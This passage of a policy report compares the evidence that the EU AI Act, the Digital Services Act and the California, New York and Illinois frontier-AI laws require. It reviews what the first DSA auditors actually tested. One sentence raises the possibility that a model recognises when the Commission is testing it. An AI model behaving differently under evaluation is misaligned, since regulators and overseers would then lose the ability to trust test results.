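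The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the rest of the list, including hiring tools. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, another reprint, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. The effectiveness of self-assessment will be hard to judge while most of the evidence is in providers' own files.

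A self-assessed provider with no test report could go unnoticed until a national regulator asks for the file. If there is no file, the regulator can order the provider to produce one, and can restrict the system or take it off the market if the provider doesn't. Fines for breaching the main high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

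### General-purpose models

Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to document how they trained and tested each model. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the postponement doesn't affect them, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

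Under the same timetable, Article 92 applies from 2 August 2026, the default for parts of the Act that have no date of their own. It lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to judge compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts, demand access to the model or its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. Its AI Office does this work, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment expanded the office's enforcement role.

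This is the furthest-reaching power over evidence in any of the laws here, but the Commission doesn't have to use it, so a developer that submits a tidy file may never face an outside test. If the Commission does test a model, it will also have to allow for the model recognising the test.

### What the Digital Services Act asks of auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The companies that run these services hire and pay the auditors. The audits cover far more than AI, but they include the algorithms that recommend posts and target advertisements.

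The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. The auditor must reach a reasonable level of assurance on each duty, using relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence. The platform must give access to its data, computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises, and may not interfere with how the auditor picks samples. The regulation counts an error in a testing environment supplied by the platform as a misstatement, so a fake environment built for the auditor would count as one.

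The demands for testing are weaker. Article 10(5) sets three minimum requirements:

- The auditor must test and analyse the platform's internal controls for every duty.
- The auditor must analyse whether the platform complies with every duty, including where algorithms are involved.
- The auditor must test compliance itself, including by testing algorithms, only where there are reasonable doubts or where the auditor considers a test necessary.

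An auditor could therefore test the approval process for changes to a recommender system and read the system's documentation without ever opening an account to see what it recommends. The regulation's preamble does state that methods for algorithmic systems "should include tests", for instance by collecting data from the live service. A preamble helps lawyers interpret a regulation but doesn't create duties.

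Whether auditors must run tests depends largely on what counts as a reasonable doubt. Reports from regulators or the auditor's own scepticism can create one. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that so many researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have raised concerns about recommender systems that it is hard to see how an auditor could have no doubts. On that reading, tests of these systems are already compulsory in practice, though most of the first auditors don't seem to have taken that view.

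### What the first auditors tested

Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audit reports in late 2024. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all of them and found that most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents, with little sign of independent testing.

Zornetta also reports that "substantive testing" was the most common approach, but in auditing that term can mean checking a sample of the company's records. These checks can find discrepancies. Zalando's auditors, for example, applied the company's method to its internal data and got different numbers from those in its published transparency report. But such checks don't show what users see on the platform. Few auditors systematically compared the transparency reports with another obvious record, the EU's public database of moderation decisions, whose data also comes from the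 platforms.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, looked more closely at four of the reports and three duties that depend on algorithms. The auditors described these checks:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the setting | Confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not establish that the setting worked throughout the period |
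| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported validating the age categories, but gave no method or accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users stated | Left the platform's ability to determine age unexamined |
| Target no ads using sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers had no such option | Noted that a contract made the data controller responsible | Tested that the system blocked forbidden keywords |

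Only two of these entries, on YouTube's recommendations and TikTok's keywords, clearly describe a test of what an algorithm did. The keyword test could still miss an advertiser who reaches people with a particular illness through their viewing habits, without using a forbidden word.

The entry for Facebook and Instagram's recommendations shows what a check of the interface can miss. Holznagel reports that campaign groups had found that the apps didn't keep a user's choice to turn off profiling. The auditor didn't mention this, although anyone who chose the option and came back to the app later could have noticed.

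Solarova and colleagues also cite research on TikTok's explanations for why a video appears. For accounts that had never posted a comment, the explanation for 34% of videos was "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that every video had an explanation would have found nothing wrong. Solarova and colleagues therefore propose audits with simulated users, in which software runs accounts with known ages and habits and records what the platform shows them. The auditor would then see something much closer to real use, although a platform might learn to recognise the accounts.

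The researchers also noticed a troubling pattern in the conclusions. TikTok received a worse conclusion when its auditor admitted that it lacked evidence, while YouTube received a positive one despite an unsupported claim about age categories. If that pattern held more widely, it would reward auditors for saying less about their limits. Four reports are too few to establish this, and the researchers saw only the public versions. The confidential versions may describe better tests.

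Some auditors ruled out the most important conclusion in advance. According to Holznagel, EY's report on YouTube gives no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and the reports on TikTok and LinkedIn contain similar statements. EY also agreed with Meta that it would not interpret the law. It audited Facebook against the wording of the DSA and, where Meta had defined a vague term, Meta's definition. For example, Facebook's threshold for users who "frequently" post illegal content began at seven infringements in a year. An audit on those terms can determine whether Facebook follows its threshold, but not whether the threshold is too lenient.

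X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was more willing to criticise its client, but it also relied on internal processes in places. It concluded that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the DSA requires. The Commission had already issued preliminary charges that X did not, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, including this one.

### Withheld conclusions

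When a DSA auditor can't reach reasonable assurance, the regulation requires the report to explain why, but it doesn't make the platform fail. In Booking.com's audit, for example, Zornetta counts 80 applicable requirements, of which the company complied with 33 and failed 17, while the auditor reached no conclusion on the other 30. The auditor had found the company's documentation too poor to rely on its controls.

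A single negative conclusion makes the overall audit opinion negative. A missing conclusion only rules out a fully positive opinion, so on the regulation's wording an auditor could still give a platform "positive with comments" after reaching no conclusion on several of its duties.

Auditors have also withheld conclusions because the Commission was investigating the same duties. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes guidance from an industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, the three firms that did 17 of the first 19 audits. It advises auditors, in many cases, not to give a conclusion on a duty under investigation, because the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Four platforms received no conclusion on their duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. Holznagel finds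 no legal basis for withholding these conclusions. The auditors' worry about contradicting the Commission is understandable, but it leaves audits without conclusions on duties where regulators already suspect a problem.

FTI didn't follow the guidance and gave X negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found, for instance, that X claimed to have assessed its data-related risks but couldn't produce the assessment. X declined to carry out the recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO belongs to the industry group and withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. X may have had other reasons for the change, and switching auditors is legal. Still, auditors are under pressure when a company can replace them after a negative report, and the Gujarat reform removed that pressure.

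Withheld conclusions also make it harder to tell whether platforms are improving. KPMG (2026), itself a DSA auditor, compared the first two rounds and found that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Together with the conclusions that were positive with comments, these add up to 100% in both rounds, so the percentages appear to leave out withheld conclusions. If auditors reached 100 conclusions in one round, 11 of them negative, and withheld five of those 11 in the next, the negative share would fall to 6/95, or about 6%, even if no platform had changed. Platforms may well have improved, but readers can't tell from the percentages without knowing how many conclusions were withheld.

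### California and New York

The US state laws cover a narrower group, the developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report serious safety incidents and to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours.

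In both states, the developer produces the evidence. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the law firm Akerman sees no clear mechanism in either state's law for verifying that a developer follows its framework. A developer that fails to publish a framework risks a fine. Ignoring a published framework is also illegal, but the violation can be penalized only if someone discovers it.

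An employee might expose a framework that failed. California protects staff who report dangers and lets them sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but Davis Wright Tremaine finds no whistleblower provisions in New York's law. Incident reports can also expose a failed framework, though only after something has gone wrong.

### What Illinois auditors must examine

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

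The auditor must examine whether the developer follows its own framework and meets the disclosure duties in the same part of the Act. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting processes to demonstrating that they operate as intended. That is a fair description, but the audit need not cover how models behave, because the Act does not require the auditor to test them.

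Evidence about behaviour can still enter the audit in two ways. The first is through the framework. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing every model for help with biological weapons and to adding safeguards before release if the model scores above 20%. The auditor would need to see the test report, check that it covers the released version and confirm that any required safeguards were in place. If the developer promises only "appropriate testing", the auditor has much less to check. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less.

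The second way is through the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban is in the part of the Act the auditor must cover, so an auditor could reasonably ask for evidence that a published safety claim about a model is true. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, which may leave the auditor examining what the developer knew rather than what the model does.

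The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" include access to the model, or what verdict the auditor should reach when evidence is missing. But the report must describe its methods and the information reviewed, so a careful reader could spot a gap. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

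The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year, as X did. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, the first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

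The table below is sorted roughly by the strength of the evidence each law requires, strongest first. Tests by an outsider rank above tests by the developer, and both rank above documents.

| Law | Strongest evidence it compels | Who produces it | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, high-risk systems with outside assessment | Tests of the system by a notified body, if the provider's tests are inadequate | Provider, then notified body | December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
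| Digital Services Act | Tests of internal controls for every duty; tests of algorithms where the auditor has reasonable doubts | Auditor hired by the platform | Already applies; first reports in 2024 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests; the Commission may add its own | Developer | August 2025; Commission's power from August 2026 |
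| AI Act, self-assessed high-risk systems | Signed test reports and automatic logs | Provider | December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit of whether the developer follows its own framework | Auditor hired by the developer, using the developer's materials | January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Published framework and incident reports | Developer | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework and incident reports | Developer | January 2027 |
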